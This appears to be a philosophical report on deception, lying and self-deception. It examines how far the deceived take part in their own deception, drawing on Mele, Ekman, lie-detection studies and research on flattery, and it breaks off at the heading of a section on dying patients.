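# Collective self-deception and the part the deceived play in deception

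## What deception, lying and self-deception are

Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief, and on the usual philosophical definition the deceiver does so intentionally. Some philosophers hold that the deceived, meaning the person or group that ends up with the false belief, is often more than a victim. The deceived may contribute to the deception by wanting the falsehood or not challenging it, and sometimes by helping to maintain it. Whether these philosophers are right depends a good deal on what counts as lying, deception and self-deception.

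### Lying and deceiving

No definition of lying commands general agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats one as traditional and divides it into four conditions. A person lies when she

1. makes a statement (the statement condition),
2. believes that the statement is false (the untruthfulness condition),
3. addresses it to another person (the addressee condition), and
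4. intends that person to believe it (the intention to deceive the addressee).

The first condition confines lying to language and to signs with an agreed meaning, such as a nod or Morse code. An unmarried man who wears a wedding ring may fool people, but he does not lie to them. The second concerns what the speaker believes, not what is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking that he is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied even though his statement is true. The addressee condition applies if two people know that the FBI is listening to their call and invent a midnight pick-up to mislead the agents. They do not lie to the agents, because they are speaking to each other. The last condition excludes jokes, fiction and formulas such as "Madam is not at home" when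 servant and visitor both take the words to mean that Madam would rather not see anyone.

Whether someone has lied does not depend on how the hearer responds. If Sophie tells Nicole that she has no homework and Nicole does not believe her, Sophie has still lied. "Deceive", however, is a success verb, like "persuade". On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. If no false belief results, there was only an attempt to deceive. Sartre's prisoner therefore lied to the guards without deceiving them about where his comrade was.

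It is also possible to deceive without lying, because deceiving doesn't require a statement, an untruth or an addressee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend John asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, Mary has deceived him without saying anything false.

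Philosophers have amended the definition of deceiving in several ways. One common amendment includes sustaining a false belief that the other person would otherwise have lost. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan went further and included merely allowing someone to go on believing a falsehood, as when an adult does not correct a child's belief in Santa Claus. They also held that people can deceive by accident, which many others reject. Some philosophers have proposed that the deceiver must use evidence, so causing a false belief with a drug would not count.

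Most critics of the traditional definition of lying attack its requirement of an intention to deceive, since people sometimes tell bald-faced lies, which speaker and hearer both know to be false. A much older revision bears more directly on the part of the deceived. The jurist Hugo Grotius held that a lie in the strict sense violates the hearer's right to judge freely, and that a hearer can give up this right. Someone who has agreed to hear untruths therefore cannot be the victim of a lie, and neither can a sick man whose friend comforts him with a falsehood that he would presumably welcome. Sissela Bok and others have objected that such definitions are too narrow, because it is surely possible to lie to a would-be murderer, who on Grotius's view has forfeited the right. On the traditional definition, the hearer's willingness does not affect whether the speaker lied, though it may affect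 how the false belief came about.

### The two paradoxes of self-deception

Self-deception is holding a false belief against the available evidence because of one's own desire or emotion. *Self-Deception* (Van Leeuwen, 2013) describes a woman whose business is about to fail. She has seen the signs and is intelligent enough to understand them, yet she believes that things are picking up and takes out a loan on that basis. She believes this because she wants the business to succeed and would be ashamed if it did not.

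Self-deception like this is familiar, but it becomes puzzling when described as ordinary deception in which one person is both deceiver and deceived. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, traces the puzzle to the assumptions that a deceiver must know or correctly believe that the claim is false, and that deceiving is always intentional. Each assumption produces a paradox. Let p stand for "the business will recover".

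The static paradox concerns a state of mind. The woman must believe that p is false, as the deceiver, and that p is true, as the deceived. She apparently holds both beliefs at the same time, and many philosophers doubt that anyone can do this, at least while fully aware of both.

The dynamic paradox concerns the process of self-deception. If a person deceives herself intentionally, she has a plan to make herself believe something false, and people normally know what they are intentionally doing. But a trick does not work on someone who knows exactly how it is being done, so the plan fails if she knows it. If she does not know it, it is hard to see in what sense the plan is hers.

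A minority of philosophers have concluded that self-deception, strictly speaking, is impossible. The others have tried to explain how it is possible, mainly in two ways.

### Intention or bias

Intentional accounts keep the comparison with ordinary deception and separate the deceiver from the deceived within one person. One way is to separate them in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes an official who destroys the records of her illegal dealings and writes false diary entries, expecting to forget that she did so. When investigators question her a year later, she consults the diary and sincerely believes that she was not involved. She never holds both beliefs at once, and the plan works because she has forgotten it. But few cases are like this. For example, a scholar can deceive himself about the quality of his article while reading the rejection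 letter.

The other way is to separate parts of the mind. Donald Davidson pointed out that believing p and believing not-p is not the same as believing the contradiction "p and not-p". Someone can hold both beliefs as long as they stay apart, and Davidson supposed that a boundary in the mind separates them. David Pears went further, at times treating the deceiving part as something like an agent. Van Leeuwen notes that a deceiving subsystem would need a goal of its own, a belief contrary to the one it spreads, and knowledge of what the main system already knows. Mark Johnston complained that Davidson's picture, read literally, makes the self-deceiver the victim of something like multiple personality.

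Mele gives up the comparison. In one ordinary sense, he observes, to deceive is just to cause a false belief, by accident or otherwise; he deceived his own son in that sense when he told him, wrongly but sincerely, that his keys were on the desk. Self-deception needs no plan and no hidden knowledge of the truth. It needs a desire that distorts how a person handles evidence. He describes four ways in which this happens:

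- A person discounts evidence against what he hopes. Don, whose paper a journal has rejected, decides that the referees misunderstood it.
- A person counts contrary evidence as support. Sid is in love with Roz, and takes her refusals and her reminders about her steady boyfriend as playing hard to get.
- A person looks away. Ann finds that her attention shifts whenever the thought of her husband's infidelity comes up.
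- A person searches one-sidedly. A historian who wants Plato to have shared her views combs the texts for signs that he did and misses plain evidence that he did not.

Mele derives four conditions from such cases, which together are enough for someone to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief. First, the belief is false. Second, the person's motives bias how she treats relevant data. Third, this biased treatment causes the belief in the normal way, not through a freak chain of events. Fourth, the data she has at the time support the opposite belief better. In 2012, after criticism, he added two more conditions, one of which is that she consciously thinks there is a significant chance that the belief is false. The two paradoxes do not arise, because the conditions do not require her to believe the opposite or to intend the result.

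A study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, which Mele discusses, supports this mechanism. In it, 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease associated with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the connection less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, whom the article did not threaten, the gap was much smaller and slightly reversed. When the reported danger was modest, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were no more sceptical than the others. It seems unlikely that the sceptical women first accepted the article and then talked themselves out of it.

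Evidence for the stronger picture, in which a person holds two contradictory beliefs at once, is harder to find. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had people hold a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it, then told them before a second trial that a change in tolerance in a certain direction was a sign of a healthy heart. Many shifted their tolerance in that direction, and most denied having tried to. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of these people believed they had not tried and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele replies that the second belief explains nothing, because a wish for good news about one's heart can make a person try harder without her believing, at any level, that she is doing so.

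The main objection to Mele is known as the selectivity problem. People want many things to be true but deceive themselves about only some of them. José Luis Bermúdez and William Talbott argue that an intention would explain the difference and that a mere desire does not. Mele answers that the amount of evidence people need for a belief depends on how bad it would be for them to be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* reports his example of a young man accused of treason. For his parents, wrongly believing him guilty would be the worse mistake, so they need little evidence of his innocence. The CIA agents who work for him may also hope that he is innocent, but they may be in danger if they wrongly trust him, so they need more evidence. Bermúdez objects that people do not deceive themselves every time their motives reduce the evidence they need for a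 belief.

That reply has some force. It shows that the bias account is incomplete, but not that people need a secret plan to deceive themselves. There is also independent evidence for the habits of thought that Mele's account relies on, but not for a deceiving subagent. On an intentional account the self-deceiver is a deceiver in the full sense, whereas on Mele's account nobody set out to deceive her, though her own wish produced what a deceiver would have produced.

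### Groups

The members of a group share a self-deception when all or most of them hold the same false belief against the evidence because of desire or emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the summative sense, because saying that the group is self-deceived means only that all or most of its members are.

A group is self-deceived as a body when the organisation itself, such as a committee or company, holds the false belief, even if many members do not privately hold it. It is unclear whether anyone has yet explained how this happens. The thesis *Institutional self-deception* argues that the existing explanations describe only self-deception in key individuals or in most of the members.

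### Four claims about the part of the deceived

The claim that the deceived take part in the deception can mean at least four things. The classification below is this report's own and runs from the weakest claim to the strongest. The example throughout is a used car whose seller knows the gearbox is failing and whose buyer drives away believing the car is sound.

1. The deceived person's own thinking is a link in the chain. The seller shows the buyer gleaming paint and a full service book, and the buyer infers that the gearbox must be in order too.
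2. A wish of the deceived makes them accept the falsehood. The buyer has set his heart on the car, and when it grinds in second gear he puts the noise down to cold weather.
3. The deceived know or suspect the truth and help. The buyer suspects that something is wrong, and turns down a mechanic's inspection because he does not want to hear the result.
4. The deceived are themselves among the deceivers. The buyer asks the seller to agree that it is only the cold, repeats the explanation to his family as the seller's expert opinion, and ends by believing it on the strength of his own campaign.

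The claim about thinking holds for almost any deception that works through evidence, since a mind has to take the evidence in. Some authors still draw a moral conclusion from it. Lee, in *Why Lying is a Greater Wrong than Trickery*, quotes the philosopher Joseph Ellin's view that the victim of mere deception "participates in his own deception", since he draws an inference and then fails to ask whether it is right. Ellin holds this only of deception that falls short of lying, and thinks the liar more responsible for the harm. The claim about wishes is stronger, because it requires that the buyer would have judged the noise correctly had he not wanted the car. This is the mechanism Mele describes, except that a second person supplies the evidence.

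On the usual definition of deception, a buyer who knows outright that the gearbox is failing cannot help the seller deceive him about it, because he has no false belief. At most, he is the seller's accomplice in deceiving somebody else. Martin and Strudler (2012) find a similar puzzle in seduction. In their view, seduction requires the complicity of the seduced, but once someone is complicit, it is unclear why we should call it seduction. So a person can be complicit in his own deception only if he merely suspects the truth, or knows it but manages not to attend to it. Van Leeuwen describes a candidate for office who is dimly aware that his campaign manager keeps giving him distorted reports about his opponent, but does not check them.

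The strength of the claim about deceivers depends on whether self-deception is intentional. If it is, the buyer who persuades himself is as much a deceiver as the seller. If Mele is right, the buyer may get help in deceiving himself without meaning to. Mele imagines a husband, Sam, who has good reason to suspect his wife Sally of an affair. Sam asks her to explain her late evenings, or offers her an innocent explanation to approve. He does not intend to deceive himself, but he has given Sally her excuse. Joint self-deception occurs when two people each depend in this way on the other's self-deception.

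Two positions build on the stronger of these claims. The conspiracy view is that the people who tell certain lies and the people who hear them maintain the lies together. The collective self-deception view is that some falsehoods that look like one party deceiving another are better understood as a group deceiving itself. These names refer to claims that several authors have made, often independently, rather than to schools of thought.

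## An ordinary lie to a trusting listener

The broadest claim about the deceived is that no deception works without their cooperation. Its best-known popular version comes from Pamela Meyer, a professional lie detector whose talk *How to spot a liar* (2011) has more than 33 million views. "Lying is a cooperative act," she says in TED's *The truth about lies* (2015). She argues that saying a lie does not by itself give it power: "Its power emerges when someone else agrees to believe the lie."

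### From believing to agreeing

The argument behind this claim has four steps.

1. A lie deceives a hearer only if she believes it.
2. Believing is something the hearer does.
3. So no lie deceives a hearer unless she does something towards it.
4. So the hearer cooperates in her own deception.

Step 1 follows from the meaning of "deceive", so strictly speaking the argument is about deceiving and not about lying.

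Step 2 is true only in a weak sense. "Believe" is an active verb, but people do not usually choose their beliefs. Someone offered a thousand pounds to believe that Paris is in Spain could not earn the money by trying. People can choose whether to check a claim, but often it does not occur to them.

Even if we grant the first three steps, the last does not follow. A tripwire brings a man down only if he walks into it, and walking is an act, usually a more deliberate one than believing, but he does not cooperate in his fall. To cooperate is to work with someone towards an end that one has at least some idea of, and nothing in the argument establishes that the hearer has any idea of the liar's end. Meyer's word "agrees" makes this gap easy to miss, because it changes "the hearer must believe" to "the hearer agrees to believe", which sounds very close to "the hearer agrees to be deceived".

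The argument would also count victims as cooperating when they cannot agree to anything. Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, discusses the example of fireflies. Male fireflies flash as they fly and land when a female of their own species flashes back. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the reply and eat the males that land. The trick works only if the male lands, which is his own act, so by the same reasoning he would be cooperating too. Krstić also describes an analysis by Jonathan Birch, in which a deceiver exploits a disposition that normally benefits the victim. This fits the trusting listener better than cooperation does, because her readiness to believe what people tell her is useful to her and the liar exploits it.

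A hearer who knowingly goes along with a lie is usually not deceived. Krstić imagines a swindler who writes that a distant uncle in Nigeria has left the reader a fortune, and asks for a transfer fee. The reader might see through the letter and send the money anyway, out of pity. The swindler gets what he wanted, but he has not deceived the reader.

Something similar is true of the cases that make Meyer's claim attractive. Her examples, in Lifehacker's account, are polite lies: the email must have gone to the spam folder, the dinner was delicious. People let these pass to avoid conflict, but often they don't believe them, so they are playing along without being deceived. The psychologist Paul Ekman would not call the compliment about dinner a lie. In *Why Don't We Catch Liars?* (1996), he reserves the word for cases where the target has had no notice that the speaker may mislead her, and the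 conventions of politeness give such notice.

### Evidence as the channel

The proposal that a deceiver must use evidence may seem to help Meyer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the proposal with examples from the philosopher G. Fuller, in which Andrew wants Ben to believe that there are vampires in England.

- Andrew gives Ben an electric shock, or drugs him, or operates on his brain, and the belief results. He has not deceived Ben.
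- Andrew gets Ben to read somebody else's book, which claims to prove that there are vampires in England, and Ben is convinced. He has not deceived Ben in this case either.
- Andrew writes such a book himself, and Ben reads it and is convinced. Now he has deceived him.

An electric shock bypasses Ben's judgement, but when he reads a book, he follows an argument and draws a conclusion, so he arrives at the false belief through his own reasoning. If the evidence requirement is right, every deceiver relies on the victim's reasoning in this way.

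The requirement does not support anything stronger, as the two books show. Ben reads each book, finds its case persuasive and changes his mind. Only Andrew's conduct differs, yet on Fuller's view one case is deception and the other is not, so Ben's contribution cannot explain the difference. One may well doubt Fuller's verdict on the borrowed book, since Andrew picks it because it will mislead. But anyone who counts both cases as deception will do so because of Andrew's choice of book, not because of anything Ben did.

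Being the channel is also much less than complicity. Ben suspects nothing and thinks that he is learning about vampires.

### Cooperation in conversation

A hearer does cooperate with a liar in one sense. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity, in which each party expects the other to say things that are true, relevant and informative enough for the purpose. One of his norms is that speakers should not say what they believe to be false. Don Fallis used this norm to define lying. Roughly, a liar says something she believes to be false and intends to break the norm by communicating it. Thomas Carson describes much the same thing in terms of trust. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, a liar invites the hearer to rely on her statement by guaranteeing that it is true, and betrays that trust.

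On both accounts, the hearer cooperates in the conversation she thinks she is having. The liar needs her cooperation, but he is not having that conversation with her. By trusting him, she accepts the risk of a lie without agreeing to be lied to, just as someone who lends a neighbour a house key accepts the risk of theft without agreeing to the theft.

In other cases, both sides know that a statement is untrue. When Shakespeare's Mark Antony says that Brutus is an honourable man, he breaks the norm openly, so the crowd can tell that he does not believe it and, by cooperating, work out that he means the opposite. Carson imagines two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits and expect the same of each other. Neither guarantees that "that is the highest I can go" is true, so on Carson's definition neither lies. The crowd and the negotiators cooperate knowing what is happening,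 and nobody ends up with the false belief.

The hardest case for this distinction is one where the hearer supplies the falsehood himself, as John does when Mary tells him about Valentino's mononucleosis. John assumes that she is answering his question, and her answer would be strange if she had been out with Valentino the night before, so he concludes that she has not seen him. Bill Clinton's statement "There is no improper relationship" relied on the same assumption, since many listeners would take it to mean that there had never been one.

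John therefore does more than believe what he hears. He draws the conclusion himself, and Mary could deny having said it. But he draws it by following the rules that Mary appears to be following, and it does not depend on what he wants to be true. He would probably draw the same conclusion if he were hoping for a reason to end the relationship. His inference contributes more to the deception than simple belief would, but in the same way. Whether he shares the blame for not asking a second question is a separate matter.

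### How often people miss lies

A large body of experiments suggests that people are not hard to fool even when they are trying to catch liars. This is evidence against the idea that deception needs a willing victim. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths. The judges did not know the speakers and were given no training or equipment for the task. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages lasting just under a minute.

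On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truthful messages but only 47% of the lies, partly because they leaned towards judging messages true. So they believed more than half of the lies, even though their task was to spot them. They had no obvious reason to want a stranger's story about a film or some missing money to be true.

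The people judging the lies may not have tried very hard, since only about one sample in eight had any special incentive to succeed. However, people who detect lies for a living did hardly better. Ekman and his colleagues raised the stakes for the liars, for example by letting them keep $50 if an interrogator believed they had not taken it. Customs officials, police officers, judges, and FBI and CIA agents still performed little better than chance on the recordings, though a third of the Secret Service agents scored above 80% in one of the experiments.

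The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker has objected that people who fail to detect lies in a laboratory may still detect them in ordinary life, where lies matter more and listeners have more to go on. Graham, in *Deception detection research*, replies that Bond and DePaulo's data also included lies told to lovers and lies told by suspects in real criminal interrogations, and that the results varied little with the setting. This answers much of the objection, but it does not cover lies that people uncover later from a receipt or a witness, because the experiments tested only what judges could notice at the time.

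Graham also points to a simpler explanation than a wish to be fooled, which is that people watch for unreliable signs of lying. In a survey across 75 countries, nearly 64% of people said, without prompting, that liars avert their gaze, and many others mentioned nervousness. The research does not support the idea that such signs reliably give liars away. Honest people who fear they won't be believed also look nervous, as Desdemona does to Othello. A listener who watches for these signs can therefore miss a lie despite wanting the truth.

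The judges in the experiments also know that they are going to hear lies, while most listeners have no such warning. The communication researcher Timothy Levine built his truth-default theory on this difference. According to Levine (2014), people passively presume that what others tell them is basically honest. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, he explains that the question of honesty does not consciously come to mind unless something triggers it, such as an obvious motive to lie.

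Levine considers this default useful. If nine statements in ten are honest, a listener who believes everything is right 90% of the time. A listener who judged as Bond and DePaulo's participants did would be right only about 60% of the time, because she would reject so many honest statements. This advantage doesn't appear in most of the experiments because they present equal numbers of lies and truths. The default does leave the listener open to the occasional lie.

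If Levine is right, Meyer's word "agrees" is badly wrong about the ordinary case, because the question of whether to believe the lie never occurs to the listener. *Lie–truth judgments*, by Levine and Street, compares his theory with a rival, the adaptive lie detector account. On that account, people weigh whatever information they have by how telling it seems, and they use the same process whether they judge a statement to be true or a lie. This makes the listener more active but no more willing to be deceived, because someone who weighs poor information sensibly can still reach the wrong answer. The case against universal cooperation therefore does not depend on which theory is right.

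### Listeners who would rather not know

Ekman thinks that liars usually give clues and that people miss them, because he correctly classified more than 80% of liars and truth tellers by measuring their faces, voices and speech in slow-motion replays. He believes people sometimes miss the clues because "we often want to be misled". A mother of several young children may have no interest in discovering her husband's affair if it takes nothing from the family. An employer who has hired an embezzler keeps missing the signs because seeing them would mean admitting the loss and his own bad judgement.

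Ekman's most famous example is Neville Chamberlain, who met Hitler on 15 September 1938. Hitler was hiding his plan to attack Czechoslovakia and needed a few more weeks to prepare. Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but had the impression of a man who would keep his word. Ekman argues that Chamberlain had to believe this, because otherwise he would have had to admit to himself that his policy had put his country in grave danger. Ekman adds that many members of the opposition, who did not have that policy to protect, distrusted Hitler. This comparison gives his explanation some support, though Chamberlain's opponents had political motives of their own, and Chamberlain may simply have misread Hitler.

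The psychologist Aldert Vrij calls this kind of reluctance the "ostrich effect". In *Pitfalls and Opportunities in Nonverbal and Verbal Lie Detection*, Vrij, Granhag and Porter (2010) explain that accepting a lie can be more tolerable or pleasant than learning the truth. They sort sixteen reasons why people fail to catch liars into three groups, and lack of motivation is only one of them. The others are the difficulty of the task and mistakes such as attending to the wrong cues.

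Ekman suggests that most people would rather be trusting than suspicious, because constant doubt would ruin friendships and marriages. He mentions preliminary, unpublished evidence that abused children living in an institution detected lies better than other children did. But a listener who prefers to trust her friends in general doesn't therefore want to believe a particular lie that one of them tells her, and she would be dismayed to discover it.

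Other people keep quiet without believing anything false. Bond and DePaulo point out that calling a statement a lie accuses the speaker of being a liar, which is a serious charge. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) propose that people may detect lies unconsciously but hesitate to say so, because an open accusation can do social harm. Ekman gives the example of a secretary who is miserable after a quarrel at home and tells her boss that she is "just fine". He may not care whether this is true, as long as she is going to do her job. If he lets the remark pass without believing it, he is being polite, and she has not deceived him.

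The remaining people, such as the employer and perhaps Chamberlain, have a stake in a particular falsehood, and their wish to believe it may help the liar. But Ekman says that they collude "unwittingly", which does not make them accomplices in the usual sense. His examples support the claim that a wish can make people accept a falsehood, but not the claim that the deceived know or suspect the truth and help anyway. Ekman also sees that the explanation has limits. Police interrogators do not want to be misled by suspects, and he attributes their poor results instead to the fact that most of the people they question lie to them and that they learn of their mistakes too late to improve.

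Vrij and colleagues include the potential buyer of a used car among the people who really want to know the truth. If such a buyer has no special attachment to the car, asks whether the gearbox is sound and believes the seller's false answer, he contributes his understanding of the words and his ordinary trust to the deception. Only the weakest of the four claims about the deceived is true of him, namely that his thinking is one of the steps by which the deception succeeds. He does not want or suspect the falsehood, and he is not one of the deceivers.

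## Flattery and the listener who welcomes it

Most people enjoy hearing that they are clever or good-looking whether or not they are, whereas a buyer with no special attachment to a car wants to hear that its gearbox is sound only if it is. Flattery is therefore a good test of the claim that deceived people's own wishes can make them accept a falsehood.

### Plutarch on self-love

Plutarch made an early and influential version of the claim in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (*How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*), an essay written around AD 100. He addressed it to Philopappus, a descendant of the kings of Commagene, and wrote about the skilled flatterer who gains the confidence of powerful men.

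Plutarch starts from Plato's remark that someone who loves himself cannot judge himself honestly, since love is blind to the faults of what it loves. Plutarch considers it natural for such a man to want every good quality, but dangerous for him to imagine that he has them. Everyone is in this sense his own first and greatest flatterer. When another flatterer arrives, the man gladly lets him in "to witness with him and to confirm his own conceits and desires".

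On this account, the flatterer mainly provides corroboration. A man's good opinion of himself is weak evidence if only he holds it. The flatterer seems to confirm it independently, but he has chosen his words to match what the man already wants to think.

Flatterers also keep other opinions away. Plutarch compares them to a painter who had painted some cocks badly and told his servant to chase real cocks away from the canvas. A flatterer likewise drives off his patron's true friends, or slanders them in secret if he can't. Medius, the leading flatterer at the court of Alexander the Great, taught that slander was worth trying even if the victim recovered, because it would leave a scar.

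Plutarch's remedy is the maxim "Know thyself", since people who regularly review their own faults will be less ready to believe a flatterer. Alexander said that his need for sleep and his passion for women made him doubt those who called him a god, though Plutarch also reports that he let his flatterers worship him and dress him like an idol.

### What the flattered person contributes

The philosophers Eylon and Heyd give the fullest modern analysis in *Flattery* (2008). They describe flattery as praise, typically excessive, that a speaker uses to win the hearer's good opinion. They argue that people can compliment or deceive themselves but cannot flatter themselves, because flattery is an attempt to win someone else's favour. This does little to weaken Plutarch's argument, which requires only that self-love inflates people's opinions of themselves before anyone flatters them.

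Eylon and Heyd hold that flattery is to compliments as lying is to assertions. But a flatterer may say something true. Suppose a student who wants a good grade tells his professor that her book is the best in the field, and it is. He would have said the same about a bad book, so his praise is no evidence of the book's quality. If the professor takes his praise as an honest compliment, she is mistaken about why he praised her, but not about the book.

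A flattered person can be wrong about herself, about the flatterer, or about both. Eylon and Heyd consider the mistake about the flatterer the essential one, because flattery succeeds only if she believes the compliment is honest.

Eylon and Heyd discuss an apparent exception, which they trace to a remark by George Bernard Shaw. A ruler may know that a courtier is flattering him and still enjoy it, because the courtier's efforts prove how powerful he is. The ruler believes nothing false, though the courtier may, if he thinks the ruler has believed his compliments. Eylon and Heyd treat this as a limiting case, but it shows that pleasing someone with flattery does not always involve deceiving him.

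Knowing about flattery in general protects people less than the ruler's example suggests. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, the conspirator Decius boasts that when he tells Caesar that Caesar hates flatterers, Caesar agrees, "being then most flattered".

Eylon and Heyd write that the recipient must "co-operate" for flattery to succeed, and that both parties share moral responsibility for the false picture. They support this in three ways. First, they think all people tend to suppress information that would cast doubt on their admirers' sincerity. Second, people who discover that they have fallen for flattery feel embarrassed and ashamed, rather than stupid or angry as victims of fraud do. Third, they compare flattery with bribery, and point out that Israeli law punishes accepting a bribe twice as severely as offering one.

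The comparison with bribery is the weakest of these arguments. An official who takes a bribe knows what he is taking, and Eylon and Heyd themselves say that a bribe is typically an open deal between the parties, while flattery depends on concealment. The point about shame is better, but people can be ashamed of their vanity without having helped anyone exploit it.

Eylon and Heyd's first point describes a real contribution to the deception, but not every recipient of flattery makes it. They concede that a crafty flatterer who avoids exaggeration may be impossible to detect, and that trusting people are among the most vulnerable. Only someone too suspicious to accept any compliment would be safe. A trusting person who meets such a flatterer is in much the same position as the car buyer with no special attachment to the car. Shared responsibility fits King Lear much better, since he had every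 reason to doubt his elder daughters' declarations of love.

Sometimes neither party sees what is going on. Eylon and Heyd distinguish the cynical flatterer, who wants a promotion or a better grade, from the obsequious one, who wants attention and friendship and does not fully understand his own motives. According to Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, the social psychologist Edward Jones called encounters in which both sides are unaware in this way an "autistic conspiracy", apparently using "autistic" in an older sense, for thinking that follows a person's wishes. The flatterer does not notice that he wants something, the recipient is happy to hear the praise, and neither has much reason to look more closely. This comes close to joint self-deception, though "conspiracy" is a misleading word for it because conspirators know what they are doing.

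### Targets and bystanders

Psychologists have tested how the wish to believe flattery affects people by comparing participants who receive compliments with participants who watch someone else receive them. Both hear the same words, but only the target can think better of herself by believing them. According to Vonk, observers tend to notice quickly when someone is trying to win favour, especially if the flatterer has lower status, while targets are less suspicious.

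Vonk's own experiments with college students, published in 2002, suggest that belief only partly explains why people like those who flatter them. *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees*, a summary in the trade magazine ISHN, reports that the students generally liked their admirers whether or not they thought the compliments were true.

Observers may also have a bias of their own, which makes them a problematic standard. The marketing researchers Chan and Sengupta, in *Observing flattery*, propose that people who see someone else receive a compliment automatically compare themselves with that person. They tested this in four experiments, which HKUST (2016), the university where Sengupta works, describes. Participants reacted to a salesperson who flattered another customer on her dress sense. Chan and Sengupta argue that the comparison makes observers envious, so they feel some immediate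 dislike of the flatterer even if they later judge the compliment sincere. If so, the gap between targets and observers is partly due to the observers' envy, and it overstates how much the targets' vanity distorts their judgement.

An earlier study by Chan and Sengupta (2010) avoids this problem because it focuses on the recipients. Fifty-five students received a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. The researchers measured the students' instant and more considered reactions to the store. According to HKUST, they asked the students again three days later about their attitudes and whether they intended to buy anything there.

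The motive behind the leaflet was obvious, and Chan and Sengupta expected people to correct for it. In their account, people judge the store less favourably when they think about it, but their favourable first reaction remains. According to the abstract, reprinted in the American Marketing Association's *Even phony flattery helps close deals*, this first reaction also has more influence on what follows than the considered judgement does.

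Another result is better evidence on whether a wish was responsible. Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, reports that flattery had a stronger effect on people who had engaged in self-criticism and a weaker one on people who had practised self-affirmation. Presumably self-criticism leaves people wanting reassurance and self-affirmation gives them some. The flattery gave neither group a better reason than the other to like the store, so the difference is hard to explain without the wish for reassurance.

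### Enjoying praise and believing it

One objection to using these experiments is that people can enjoy praise without believing it. A student may come to like a shop that compliments her clothes without concluding that she dresses well. Vonk told Reuters Health that flattery feels good "even if you know that the flattering comments may not be entirely accurate". Flattery influences someone who responds this way, but it does not give her a false belief about herself, and if she also sees why the flatterer is praising her, she is not deceived at all.

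For *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer. They told some players beforehand that the computer's praise had nothing to do with how well they were playing. These players still felt better about the game and the computer than players who received neutral feedback.

Later findings were less uniform. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson*, a study of virtual classmates, cites an experiment in which only people with a lot of computer experience responded to a computer's flattery as they would to a person's. They would presumably be the least likely to believe that a simple program admired them, so it seems more likely that they enjoyed the praise without believing it.

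In other cases, people enjoy praise more when they find it more credible. In *Sincere praise and flattery* (2023), people rated feedback from computer-generated faces for how reliable it seemed and how happy it made them. Sincere praise scored highest on both, followed by flattery and then the control feedback. Because flattery still seemed somewhat more reliable than the control feedback, these averages don't show whether people can enjoy praise they don't believe at all.

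An experiment to separate enjoying praise from believing it would have to measure what people believe about themselves, not how much they like the person who praises them. It could ask participants how likely they are to be in the top half of a group, reward them for accurate answers, and ask again after praising them. If praise makes them happier but their estimates stay the same, they are only enjoying it. If their estimates rise more than their estimates for a stranger would on equally good evidence, their wish to believe the praise has affected what they believe.

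David Eil and Justin Rao ran a similar experiment, but with accurate information instead of flattery. In *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011), they ranked participants in groups of ten by their scores on an intelligence test and by how attractive the others found them after short speed dates. Participants estimated their own rank, then revised the estimate each time they learned whether they ranked above or below a randomly chosen member of the group.

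Probability theory determines how far they should have moved. Someone who initially considers all ten ranks equally likely gives herself a 50% chance of being in the top five. That chance should rise to 78% if she learns that she ranks above one randomly chosen member, and fall to 22% if she learns that she ranks below one.

Eil and Rao found that people followed the rule fairly closely after good news. After bad news they were much less predictable, did not give the information its proper weight, and became reluctant to learn their true rank. When the ranks were assigned at random, good and bad news had similar effects. Some later experiments have not found this asymmetry, so it may depend on the task.

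Eil and Rao's experiment is better evidence of biased belief than the studies of flattery, because it concerns what people thought of themselves. It also suggests that the wish to think well of oneself mainly weakens the effect of criticism, since the participants did not greatly overreact to good news. Flattery may therefore last more because people resist the criticism that would correct it than because they find praise irresistible. But the participants had no reason to distrust the information, so the experiment can't show that people believe praise from someone who obviously wants something.

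### When welcoming praise becomes complicity

Someone who is flattered is complicit in the deception only if she at least suspects the truth. On Mele's account, a wish can mislead a person who has no such suspicion. Her vanity helps to explain why the flattery worked, and other people may reasonably criticise her for it, but wanting to believe the compliment does not make her the flatterer's accomplice.

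Observers do criticise people who fall for flattery. *Too Naïve to Lead* (2025) found that flattery has costs for leaders who appear to have fallen for it, and for their organisations. As the title indicates, observers see such leaders as naive. Naivety is almost the opposite of complicity, since an accomplice sees or suspects what the flatterer is doing and a naive leader does not.

Lear is a harder case because he does more than welcome praise. Before dividing his kingdom, he asks his three daughters which loves him most, and he disinherits Cordelia when she refuses to compete. He gives the other two a strong reason to exaggerate and shows that he will punish honesty. That makes him partly responsible for the flattery even if he believes every word. He is complicit only if he also suspects that the speeches are a performance and prefers not to know. Eylon and Heyd say that he should know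 better "and perhaps even does", which leaves open whether he is complicit.

How someone treats frank friends is probably a better sign of such a suspicion than how much he enjoys praise, but it is not conclusive. Plutarch observes that harsh or badly timed criticism drives people towards flatterers, so a man may avoid his critics only because they are painful to listen to.

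## A dying patient, the family and the doctor

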